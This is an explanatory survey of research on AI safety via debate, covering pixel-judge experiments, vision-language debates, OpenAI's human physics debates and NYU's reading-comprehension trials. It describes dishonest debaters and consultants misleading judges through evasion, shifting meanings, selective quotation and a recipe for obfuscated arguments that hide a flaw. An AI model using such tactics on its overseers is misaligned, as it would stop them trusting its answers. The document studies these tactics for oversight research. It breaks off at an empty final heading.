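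Some invented figures show how this can happen. Averaged over all masks, the judge gives a picture of a 5 a probability of 0.55 of being a 5 and 0.25 of being an 8. But one unusual combination of cells makes the judge 99% sure of an 8, while the best combination for a 5 makes it only 98% sure. A full-strength consultant finds the unusual combination and says 8. In a debate, the proposer controls only half the cells. If it says 8, the opponent can spoil the combination and lower the probability of an 8 to 0.1. If it says 5, the opponent's best reply might still leave the probability of a 5 at 0.6. The proposer therefore gives the true answer, 5, because the opponent can do less damage to the case for it.

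Debate looked much better in the 2018 comparison with a single random mask. Against the average over all masks, its advantage is at most 2.9 points, even if one picks the best strength for the players on each set of images. On four of the six sets it is under one point. All the results also remain far below what the oracle showed to be possible, for example 73.6% against 96.8% on whitened Fashion-MNIST. The experimenters concluded that the opponent mainly acts as a regulariser, keeping the proposer away from rare masks that fool the judge. They saw little sign that a dispute lets the judge settle questions it could not settle otherwise, which is the deeper benefit expected from the complexity argument.

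That conclusion is fair, but limiting exploitation is still useful. A developer who wants to use a powerful system may not be able to reduce its strength to the harmless level, and would have trouble finding that level without correct answers. Debate gave roughly the same accuracy across the whole range of strengths. The averaging benchmark is also unusually strong on these images, because a random patch of a shoe usually looks a little like part of a shoe. As the experimenters note, random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about the book, and an average of many readers' guesses from those lines might be consistently wrong.

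Judge accuracy behaves differently from answer accuracy. On every set except raw MNIST, it first rises as the consultant gets stronger and finds clearer evidence, then falls when the consultant begins to exploit the judge. The peak comes 78% to 95% of the way to full strength. In debate, a stronger opponent usually makes the proposer's label slightly more honest but makes the judge less accurate, since the opponent uses its cells to confuse the case. With both players at their best common strength, consultancy has the higher judge accuracy on four of the six sets, partly because a consultant can use all four cells to make its case and a debating proposer only two. The experimenters suggest trying a split of three and one.

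### Judges that learn the game

In the second half of the rerun, the experimenters let the judge learn from the games, so that it could stop treating chosen cells as random ones. At each step, the players looked for their best moves against the current judge. The judge then adjusted its weights slightly to make the true label more likely given the cells it had seen, and the next game used the updated judge. The players were still a search procedure and did not learn.

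Exact search would take too long against a judge that keeps changing, so each game gets 1,296 evaluations per picture. A consultant tries 1,296 random masks. In two-turn debate, the proposer tries 36 pairs of cells, with 36 replies to each. In four-turn debate, each player tries six cells per turn (6⁴ = 1,296).

The experimenters also tested three roles for the opponent. In the first, it is a pure critic and only tries to lower the judge's score for the proposer's label. In the second, it must name its own label immediately after the proposer does, and it tries to make that label score higher. The third is the same, except that the opponent names its label only after all four cells are visible. For each kind of debate, they trained a second judge as a control. This judge receives the four chosen cells in shuffled order, which hides who revealed each one. The table gives judge accuracy on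 MNIST in percent, with the shuffled control in brackets.

| Game | Judge doesn't know the claimed label | Judge knows the claimed label |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| Two turns, pure critic | 92.3 (87.0) | 93.3 (94.1) |
| Four turns, pure critic | 85.2 (73.7) | 88.9 (87.9) |
| Two turns, rival label named first | 58.4 (57.9) | 94.0 (93.3) |
| Four turns, rival label named first | 58.6 (57.8) | 88.3 (88.1) |
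| Two turns, rival label named last | 87.8 (86.8) | 94.1 (93.8) |
| Four turns, rival label named last | 81.4 (72.5) | 88.8 (87.6) |

Debate never does clearly better than consultancy here. The same is true on whitened Fashion-MNIST, where there is far more room for improvement. When the judge knows the claimed label, consultancy scores 75.5% and two-turn debate scores between 75.3% and 76.1%, while a network that sees the whole picture reaches 97%. So the fact that both games score close to the maximum on MNIST doesn't fully explain their tie there.

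On whitened Fashion-MNIST, replacing the frozen judge with a trained one raised the consultant's answer accuracy from 50.6% to 75.5%, but raised two-turn debate only from 73.3% to around 75% or 76%. An opponent and a trained judge seem to fix much the same problem, so adding one helps little when the other is already there. Training alone doesn't explain the size of the improvement, because other things changed too, including the judge's architecture. The consultant also searched only 2.2% of the masks, which by itself makes freak combinations harder to find.

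Knowing who revealed each cell helps a judge that doesn't know the claimed label. With a pure critic, the advantage over the shuffled control is 5.3 points in two-turn debate and 11.5 in four-turn debate. The judge may simply be using the proposer's cells to infer the claimed label, which is usually right, rather than benefiting from an understanding of the adversarial rules. When the judge gets the label directly, the advantage nearly disappears, and in one case the control does better.

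A judge that knows the proposer's label usually accepts it, and in every game the judge's accuracy is almost identical to the proposer's. The judge must still provide some oversight, though this agreement alone doesn't show it, because the proposer isn't rewarded for truth itself. If the judge gave every label the same score, the proposer could name any of the ten. The proposer is right 94% of the time because the judge gives enough false labels lower scores to make honesty the better strategy.

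The very low scores in the middle of the table come from a flaw in the rules. If the proposer's label is strong, the opponent can do no better than name the same one. Both players then get the same score whatever the judge sees, so neither gains by choosing carefully which cells to reveal, and the judge learns about as much as it would from random cells. The proposer still names the right label 88% to 94% of the time. The 2018 proposal also allows both players to give the same answer, so this flaw could matter outside the pixel game. Making the opponent wait until the end to name its label gives it a reason to look for damaging evidence again, and the experimenters recommend testing this rule with language models.

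The experimenters couldn't explain why four-turn debate generally does worse than two-turn debate. One possible cause is that the search covers only six cells per turn. In the exact games against the frozen judge, four-turn debate matched two-turn debate on answer accuracy and beat it on judge accuracy, so the longer format isn't inherently worse. The amount of search also affects consultancy, whose judge accuracy on whitened Fashion-MNIST fell from 76.6% to 73.5% when the consultant tried 324 masks instead of 1,296. On CIFAR-10, with both games limited to 144 masks, two-turn debate was about one point ahead of consultancy, which the experimenters estimated was not statistically significant.

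One version of the judge learned to say whether the proposer's label was correct, while the others learned to name the digit. In ten of this version's thirteen variants, answer accuracy ended at about 10%, the same as random guessing. The judge's training error kept falling anyway, so it was a misleading measure of progress. A likely reason for the failure is that a judge that sees mostly false labels can get a very low error by rejecting everything, which leaves the proposer with nothing to gain from a true label.

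### A very small language

The players in all these games can show evidence but can't comment on it. The experimenters tried adding the smallest possible form of argument by letting a player attach a 0 or a 1 to each cell it reveals. The symbols have no meaning at the start, so they can help only if the players and the judge find a use for them during training.

The symbols didn't help. They changed judge accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.3 points across consultancy, two-turn debate and four-turn debate on whitened Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The judge did pay attention to them, but in the debates the proposer used its symbols mostly to repeat its label, which the judge already had. The symbols carried almost no further information about the true label.

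Four bits are very different from a spoken argument, so this result is weak evidence about debates in ordinary language. The experimenters also give a more general reason to expect a null result in games like this one. A judge with the evidence and unlimited computation could work out every relevant argument for itself. Arguments help a judge that can't do all that work, because the players do some of it. On this view, arguments should help most when there is a capability gap between the players and the judge, but the pixel game has an information gap.

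### Freeze the judge or train it?

Irving and colleagues objected to training the judge alongside the players because it gives the judge answers that debate should be able to do without. The 2026 experimenters base their case for such training on the theory. In the complexity argument, the judge has limited computing power but makes no systematic mistakes, and it knows that one player is trying to win the case and the other to defeat it. A judge trained on random cells does make systematic mistakes and doesn't know the players' aims. If debate beats consultancy with that judge, the reason may be that an opponent makes the judge's mistakes harder to exploit. Training the judge alongside the players removes many of those mistakes, so any remaining advantage would have to come from the adversarial structure, and the experimenters found hardly any. They accept that this isn't a realistic way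 to supervise a system, because real judging ultimately depends on people, whom developers can train only to a limited extent.

In these experiments, an opponent protects a frozen judge, whose weaknesses nobody can repair, but adds little in these pictures for a trained judge that has learned the game well. People fall somewhere between the two. They can understand that a player picked the evidence to win, which the 2018 judge could not, but they don't get thousands of corrected verdicts on the questions they most need help with.

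A compromise would be to train a judge on questions with known answers and then use it on harder ones. The pixel experiments can't show whether such training carries over to harder questions, because the judge was trained and tested on the same kind of picture. Researchers have since trained judges for debates about texts as well.

### Describing the picture in words

Vision-language models take both pictures and text, so as players they can talk about an image as well as reveal parts of it. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had two of these models debate questions about a picture in front of a language model that couldn't see it. The questions came from three collections covering perception, mathematics and college-level subjects. Each debater first gave its own answer, and the two debated only when their answers differed, so neither had to defend an answer it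 hadn't chosen. The judge read a description of the picture from each debater and two rounds of argument. In the consultancy version, the judge questioned a single model about its answer.

| Model | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy | Model's own accuracy on the disputed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5% | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6% | 55.3% | 45.2% |
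| Molmo-D | 58.7% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| Molmo-O | 59.3% | 46.5% | 30.7% |

Debate helped the weaker models most and hardly improved on consultancy for the best one. Every consultant except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge more often than it was right. In debate, a model's win rate stayed close to its accuracy. Adhikari and Lapata also fine-tuned an older model, LLaVA-1.5, on the judge's reasoning and tested it on a collection it had not trained on. Its average accuracy rose from 45.3% to 52.1% with reasoning from debates and fell to 43.4% with reasoning from consultancies.

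This result is more favourable to debate than that of the 2026 pixel game with trained judges, but the set-ups differ. The judge had 32 billion parameters and the debaters 7 billion each, so its only disadvantage was that it could not see. Some of the improvement on mathematics may have come from the judge's own reasoning about the descriptions. The debaters were also not trained to win, so they exploited the judge's weaknesses much less than a full-strength search does. When one debater was far better than the other, as when Molmo-O faced Qwen2.5-VL on the perception questions, the answers got worse under both methods.

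Every revealed pixel or cell is genuine, but a model that argues in words can describe an object that isn't in the picture. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with a false description can mislead the judge, and suggest giving the judge partial sight of the image. That may not help much. In the tests in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), access to the picture improved model judges' performance by less than 3% on one benchmark and less than 5% on another. Some judges answered a question correctly when asked directly, then preferred someone else's wrong answer because it contained more information.

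## People debating a hidden photograph, and OpenAI's early trials with human debaters

In 2018, Irving and colleagues built a website that let players talk, which the pixel game did not. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that a third person, the judge, cannot see. The experimenters pick one of the two players at random to be the liar. Both players speak to the judge in ordinary language and draw rectangles on the photograph. The judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Anything the players say may be false, but each may also reveal one pixel during the debate, and that pixel is always genuine.

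### Why one pixel goes a long way

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, draws a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue that the photograph shows a dog, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice draws a thin upright rectangle through the spot and replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom. Bob now has to say whether those pixels are green. If he says they are, Alice reveals one and wins. If he admits they are not, he needs a new story that also fits everything he has said so far.

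Irving and colleagues did not think that one pixel each was a serious restriction. Alice can simply state the colour of a pixel. If she is lying, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't reveal it, he admits that she is right. Alice can make a hundred more such statements, and Bob's one pixel is still enough because he needs to catch only one lie. The judge in the digit game learned the brightness of six pixels at most, but this judge can learn many more colours, limited only by the length of the debate and how much of it the judge can follow.

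OpenAI's researchers found it "extremely difficult to lie" against someone who knew how to play, and the honest player usually won. But they played informally, published no win rates, and left a formal experiment to future work. They wrote in their blog post that they usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. Inventing a detailed picture quickly is hard for a person, so some of the honest player's advantage may have come from that difficulty rather than from the rules.

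### Agreeing on the pixels and disagreeing about the animal

One player described several games on the forum LessWrong. The honest side did better when everyone talked quickly, because it could point out the eyes, nose, ears and paws at once, while the liar had to check every new lie against the earlier ones. The player suggested removing this handicap by giving the liar a real photograph of the other animal to describe, such as the closest match in a database.

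Pixels were most useful for settling the shape of the pupils. If one player draws a tall, narrow box around a pupil and the other draws a square one, some pixel must lie in only one of the boxes, and revealing it shows who is right. Whiskers are good evidence for a cat, but they were much harder to establish because a single light pixel could just as well be white fur or a reflection. The judge would need to see a whole line of light pixels against darker ones to recognise a whisker.

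Knowledge of animals mattered too. In one game the player argued that the animal was a cat because it had a tortoiseshell coat, which dogs cannot have. A judge who didn't know this would have had to trust the player, and might just as easily have believed an invented rule about coats, since no pixel could disprove it. In another game, which the same person judged, the debater arguing for a cat agreed with the other side about the animal's colouring, apparently without knowing that only dogs have it.

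The most serious problem arose when the players agreed on every pixel. If the photograph showed a dark-furred cat, the liar could say that a patch of its chest was a chocolate Labrador's nose. Both players would agree that the patch was dark, so revealing it would settle nothing. Colleagues of the player once debated a drawing so ambiguous that one sincerely saw a cat and the other a dog, and each thought they were the liar. They could only argue about what the pointed ears and round pupils implied.

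In the comments, a reader raised the argument about unused pixels. The player replied that a liar could tell many small lies, such as calling a light grey pixel medium grey. Revealing a pixel to expose one of these would hardly convince the judge, and the honest player would then have no pixel left to expose a bigger lie. The reader proposed using numerical colour values and ruling against anyone who relied on impressions. An honest player could then list many values, and even a slight advantage for the truth might be enough to steer training towards honesty. The player agreed that if there were no limit on talking, both sides could dictate the whole picture and let the judge check one pixel from each. In real uses, however, the judge's time is limited. For disputed inferences, the reader suggested only that the honest side educate the judge, perhaps by pointing to a textbook, and had no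 solution if that failed.

Irving and colleagues had considered one kind of disputed inference, where the judge can check the logic without understanding the subject. For example, players debating a mathematical proof thousands of pages long might narrow it down to a single step: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and so this free functor is unique. Someone who has never heard of a functor can still see that the conclusion follows. But they expected readers to be uneasy about this, and asked whether a player could slip in a step that only looked logical. Checking the logic also doesn't help with the ambiguous drawing, because no rule of logic determines how much a pointed ear should count against a round pupil.

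The player was also worried about a liar who offers five arguments when the honest side can refute only one. Under the 2018 proposal, refuting one is enough to win. Competitive debating instead penalises a speaker who leaves any argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues admitted that judges might find their rule unnatural. They suggested that when a case rests on several weak pieces of evidence, players state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack it only if that confidence is too high.

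### Experiments without any AI

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that researchers could study whether people can judge such disputes well before machines can debate well, by having people play all three roles. Such experiments require expertise in human reasoning and experimental design, which most AI researchers lack. In an accompanying blog post, Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was hiring social scientists for this work.

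Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge willing to correct a bias once someone points it out could end up less biased, while a judge who likes having the bias confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it. They therefore wanted to know whether selection or training could produce better judges. They were encouraged by the Good Judgment Project, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals, and that brief training in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or more.

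In a useful experiment, the experimenters must know the correct answer, but the judge must not be able to guess it easily. The full argument must be too long for one debater to write out, yet the judge needs some facts to check. The liars must be skilled, because beating a clumsy liar proves little. There must also be no "tells", signs of lying that people show but an AI system might not. The photograph game fails this last condition because a judge can give each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, and the liar will usually struggle.

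Avoiding tells can cause a different problem, as it did in an informal theoretical computer science debate about whether two complexity classes, P and BPP, are probably equal. To reduce tells, the debaters wrote most of the transcript with little input from a layperson, planning to show it to other judges later. Even the layperson who had been present chose the liar, having misunderstood the question in a simple way that the honest debater never discovered. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout but still showed the finished transcript to a second group.

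### Physics questions and new rules

A team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 on trials with human debaters, described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020). The debates used short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team had also tried debates about hidden texts. It preferred physics because the judge had to deal with unfamiliar concepts, so the gap between debaters and judge was one of capability rather than information.

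At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of judges who had seen nothing and judges who had read a single explanation. That explanation might be right or wrong, much like in the later consultancy baseline. The team dropped this plan because the workers rushed, and because debates were still unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The new goal was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. To reach it, the team ran small trials, looked for ways a liar could win, and changed the rules to stop them. This made progress faster but did not produce the kind of comparison that later controlled trials did.

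Liars in the free-text debates won by being evasive. When an honest debater asked what would happen if the ice had an uneven density, the liar pretended not to understand and asked a question in return. Sometimes a liar set up the problem misleadingly and then made only true statements within that framework. The team responded by having both debaters present and attack arguments at the same time, so that neither could set the terms alone. Each argument had two to four short claims. The debaters then picked one disputed claim and spent the next round on it alone. They repeated this until the dispute was small enough for the judge to decide, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

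Narrowing the debate in this way made ambiguous language more dangerous. One liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. The argument works only if "the iceberg" changes its meaning along the way:

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would that increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| Ice and air together | No | Yes |
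| Ice alone | Yes | No |

A liar can say they meant the ice alone if challenged on the first step, or the ice and air together if challenged on the second. The judge sees only one of these challenges in detail and may not notice the switch.

The team addressed this with cross-examination. With AI debaters, the software saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant without revealing which step is under attack. If the copy's answers are consistent, the opponent attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If they vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. People cannot be copied, so human debaters either rewound the debate after an unexpected answer or, in a version the team had not yet tested, called in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. With perfect play, cross-examination expands the class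 of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, where even writing down a solution can take exponentially long.

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes several later rules. If a debater's claims are all true but misleading, one rule lets the opponent make the next round about whether they support the conclusion. Another deducts a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic. Without this deduction, a liar could keep returning to the same question and prevent the debate from reaching a decision. Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can regain the points by exposing it, while a liar facing a sound argument loses them because there is no mistake to find.

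The rule for scoring probabilities also had to change. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the liar says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the liar wins 98% of the time. The new rule scores debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Relative to the honest debater, the liar then gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

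Even with better rules, the team needed judges who paid attention but didn't already know the answers. Candidates had to answer all five questions correctly on a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. In August 2020, Barnes asked for outside volunteers to try to break the rules, and considered offering prizes for dishonest wins. The same call, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters.

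### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

All of these rules help an honest debater who knows where the liar's mistake is, but in some physics debates the honest debater knew only that the liar had made a mistake somewhere.

Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one pipe than from another. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the liar could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt water farther. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not say which step had failed. The judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but only by weighing two large arguments against each other,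 which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An example adapted from theirs uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test can show that it is not prime without finding its factors. A liar who claims that it is prime can argue as follows:

1. No prime up to some number X divides it.
2. No prime between X and its square root divides it.

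Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so one of these statements must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If they could always choose the half of the remaining range that contains the factor, they would find it in about a thousand choices. They can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so almost every statement the judge examines will be true.

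The judge can't simply rule against long arguments, because honest ones may be long too, and a liar can always say that an honest argument contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano did not think RSA-2048 would defeat debate, since the honest side could explain that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. For their physics questions, they saw no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments. They had expanded less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a single step.

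They also describe how to build obfuscated arguments. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second statement is false; otherwise the first one is. Defending each statement in the same way gives four statements, only one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and neither the liar nor the honest debater knows which one is false.

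Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that people can do this reliably in ordinary language. They had written several such arguments and concluded from them that a practised debater could probably produce more. The tactic was harder to assess in free-text debates because liars already had easier ways to cause confusion.

If the problem is general, debate can support only arguments that are short enough to check almost completely or that still hold despite a few mistakes. Barnes and Christiano thought many important decisions depended on neither kind. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence in a conclusion, even if the expert has no argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

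A theoretical answer, prover-estimator debate, followed in 2025. One player breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other only has to assign each a probability. The first player must then identify a probability that is too high or too low, so hiding a flaw from both players no longer helps the liar. An honest argument is guaranteed to be able to win only if it is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change its conclusion.

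## People debating stories the judge cannot read

In OpenAI's physics trials, the judge saw the whole problem, and the team never got as far as comparing accuracy with and without a debate. A group at New York University (NYU) led by Samuel Bowman instead hid a long story from the judge, much as the pixel game had hidden an image, and counted how often people chose the right answer.

The questions came from *QuALITY* (2021), a multiple-choice dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues. It has 6,737 questions on English texts of about 5,000 tokens (roughly words), most of them science-fiction stories from the free online library Project Gutenberg. The question writers read each text in full. Pang and colleagues then gave five other people 45 seconds per question to find the answer by skimming or searching. About half of the questions counted as hard, meaning that most of these five people failed.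 On a sample of 367 questions, the majority answer of three careful readers with no time limit was right 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% on the hard ones.

These questions meet several of the conditions Irving and Askell set for a useful experiment. To turn a question into a debate, the experimenters keep the correct option and a tempting wrong one, and assign each to someone who has read the story.

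### Quotations in place of pixels

A debater can support a claim by quoting the story. In the group's 2023 experiment, software checked each quotation and highlighted it in yellow, so the judge knew the words were genuine. A debater could choose which words to show but could not falsify them, as with the revealed pixels in the MNIST debate.

The likeness ends there, because a debater also tells the judge what the quotation means, and the words around it may change that meaning. In one story, doctors alter people's bodies for life on harsh planets, and the judge had to decide the main benefit of becoming one of these "changelings". The right answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences, but a lone consultant had to argue for superhuman powers. He quoted a line about the advantages of changeling bodies. When the judge asked for the text that followed, he gave the start of the next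 sentence and then skipped to a remark that high pay had attracted few people. The position numbers beside the quotations showed a gap. The judge insisted on seeing the missing words, "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling", and raised the probability of the right answer from 60% to 90%.

Every quotation in that exchange was accurate, but the judge found the omission only by asking about it repeatedly over nine rounds. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing words.

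### Two null results in 2022

The group's early experiments used written arguments with no live exchange. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced freelance writers. Each question had one argument for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. Each argument could be at most 500 characters long and included one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose a correct answer and 50 cents for each they persuaded to choose a wrong one. They produced 2,944 arguments about 112 texts.

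The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the whole story. Some saw only the story, others also saw quotations for both answers, and others saw the story, quotations and arguments. On the largest group of questions, about half the total, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Quotations without arguments also gave the best result on the remaining questions.

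A survey of 91 workers fits this pattern. Those who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter had decided to ignore the arguments because they found them misleading. When arguments were shown, each extra quotation supporting an answer made workers 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose it. A debater could take advantage of this by quoting more, whether or not the answer was right.

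More time didn't seem to help, since a pilot with time limits between 60 and 120 seconds had found almost no difference. Parrish and colleagues suspected instead that the arguments failed because their writers worked independently, so neither side pointed out the other's mistakes.

*A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) called the finding only a very slight reason to think that debate would be hard to use in practice. In the comments, Christiano strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, and said that it would be significant evidence against debate if they couldn't. Barnes was more doubtful about debates over texts. In her own trials, debaters often couldn't explain why a passage seemed to imply something, because they had picked it up from style and word choice. Ten weak quotations could also be hard to combine, since the debater had to estimate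 how much each one contributed and whether they repeated the same evidence.

Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals. New professional writers (the paper reports both 10 and 12) each answered an existing argument and could add quotations. This time the experimenters tested 32 judges, kept the best 16 and allowed them up to five minutes per judgment. The judges still had access to the story. They answered once after the first arguments and again after the rebuttals, or, in the comparison condition, after seeing only the corresponding quotations.

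Judges could also abstain. At first, the payments made abstaining worthwhile for judges who were less than 60% sure, and later for those who were less than 75% sure. The table shows the judges' second judgments in percent.

| When abstaining paid | What the judge saw besides the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% sure | Quotations | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Below 60% sure | Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
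| Below 75% sure | Quotations | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| Below 75% sure | Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

Excluding abstentions, accuracy under the first payment scheme was 81% with quotations alone and 78% with the full exchange. Under the second scheme, it was 83% for both. Neither the arguments nor the move from the first judgment to the second had a statistically significant effect.

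Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. Parrish and colleagues reread a sample and rated the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average, for both right and wrong answers. Between 85% and 90% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the opposing argument. The researchers attributed some of the difficulty to interpretive questions, such as those about a story's mood, where the supposedly wrong answer was partly defensible. They concluded that debate might not suit reading comprehension but could still help with highly technical questions.

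### Debates that last until the judge stops them

For the 2023 experiment, Michael and colleagues kept the dataset but changed most of the procedure. They used only hard questions about science-fiction stories, and dropped any that a reader could answer from a sentence or two of the text. The judge now saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from NYU's competitive debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument.

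The judge began each debate by assigning probabilities to the two answers. The debaters then wrote their opening statements simultaneously, so neither could frame the question for the other. In later rounds they took turns, each writing up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. After every round the judge updated the probabilities, which the debaters could see. The judge could also ask questions or demand particular evidence, and only the judge could end the debate. In pilots without this last rule, debaters repeated old disputes or stopped too soon because the honest debater overestimated how convincing their case already was.

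Judges earned a score, used for a leaderboard and not for pay, of

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm rewards honest probabilities, and the second term discourages judges from reading large parts of the story through quotations. The penalty is small. A judge who is 90% sure expects a score of about −0.47 before the penalty, and one who is 92% sure expects about −0.40, so even a two-point rise in confidence is worth another round.

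Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, and in both formats the judge could keep asking questions for as long as they liked. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in place of the human debaters. All the judges were human.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
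| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by 10 percentage points (p = 0.04). The sample is small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The result remained just significant (p = 0.0487) when Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges. But they began collecting debates in February and introduced consultancy only in June, when participants had plenty of practice with debates and were still learning how to question a consultant. Some of the gap may therefore reflect more practice with debate.

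Debates were also shorter, at 68% of the length of consultancies, and revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Consultants were less persuasive despite quoting more. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate gains credibility when the opponent can't refute it, while a consultant can only offer more evidence.

The calibration error in the table is the average gap between judges' stated confidence and how often they were right. It was lowest in human debate, but judges who were at least 95% sure after such a debate were right only 88% of the time. In a talk about the project, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman said that judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions, even after months of practice.

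The scoring rule penalizes such mistakes heavily. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Going to 99% gains about one point if the answer is right and loses 5.6 if it is wrong. Together with the penalty for extra rounds, this explains how judges in the other three formats could be right 74% to 80% of the time and still score below −1, which is worse than if they had stopped immediately at 50%.

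### How the judges went wrong

In "The Cool War", a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans, and the judge has to decide whether he wants them as scapegoats or wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The first answer is correct. A consultant arguing for the second quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge asked for a plot summary, the opening and closing lines of the story, and the best evidence for the first answer. The consultant admitted that the police had arrested the Cubans but didn't mention that Pashkov had framed them. After eleven rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

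In the debate on this question, the dishonest side used the same line, and after one round the judge assigned a 70% probability to the wrong answer. The honest side then quoted the passage where Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car for the police to find. After three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

Michael and colleagues classified the causes of every wrong verdict in the human sessions and counted some verdicts under several causes. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This problem should get worse as consultants become more skilled or the source material gets longer, because the judge has to guess what to ask for.

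Failures in debate looked more avoidable. In 46% of them the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In a quarter the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other, and in another 8% the judge changed their mind and stopped at once. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations. The two most accurate judges, both from the research team, were right in all 36 human debates they judged, so careful judging may raise accuracy by several percentage points. However, the accuracies imply only about 25 failures in each format, which is a small sample.

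Flawed questions accounted for other mistakes. The researchers estimated from the debaters' ratings of the official answers that even someone who had read the whole story would agree with the answer key only about 92.5% of the time.

The failures also bear on the 2018 rule that exposing one lie should win the debate. Michael and colleagues did not impose this rule, because an honest debater can misread a story, but their judges usually turned against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. In one debate, the debater with the correct answer invented a second woman to explain away a killing. The opponent exposed the invention, and the judge assigned the wrong answer a 99% probability. Penalising lies helps judges reach the correct answer only if the debater defending it has no reason to lie and makes no serious mistakes.

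### GPT-4 as debater and consultant

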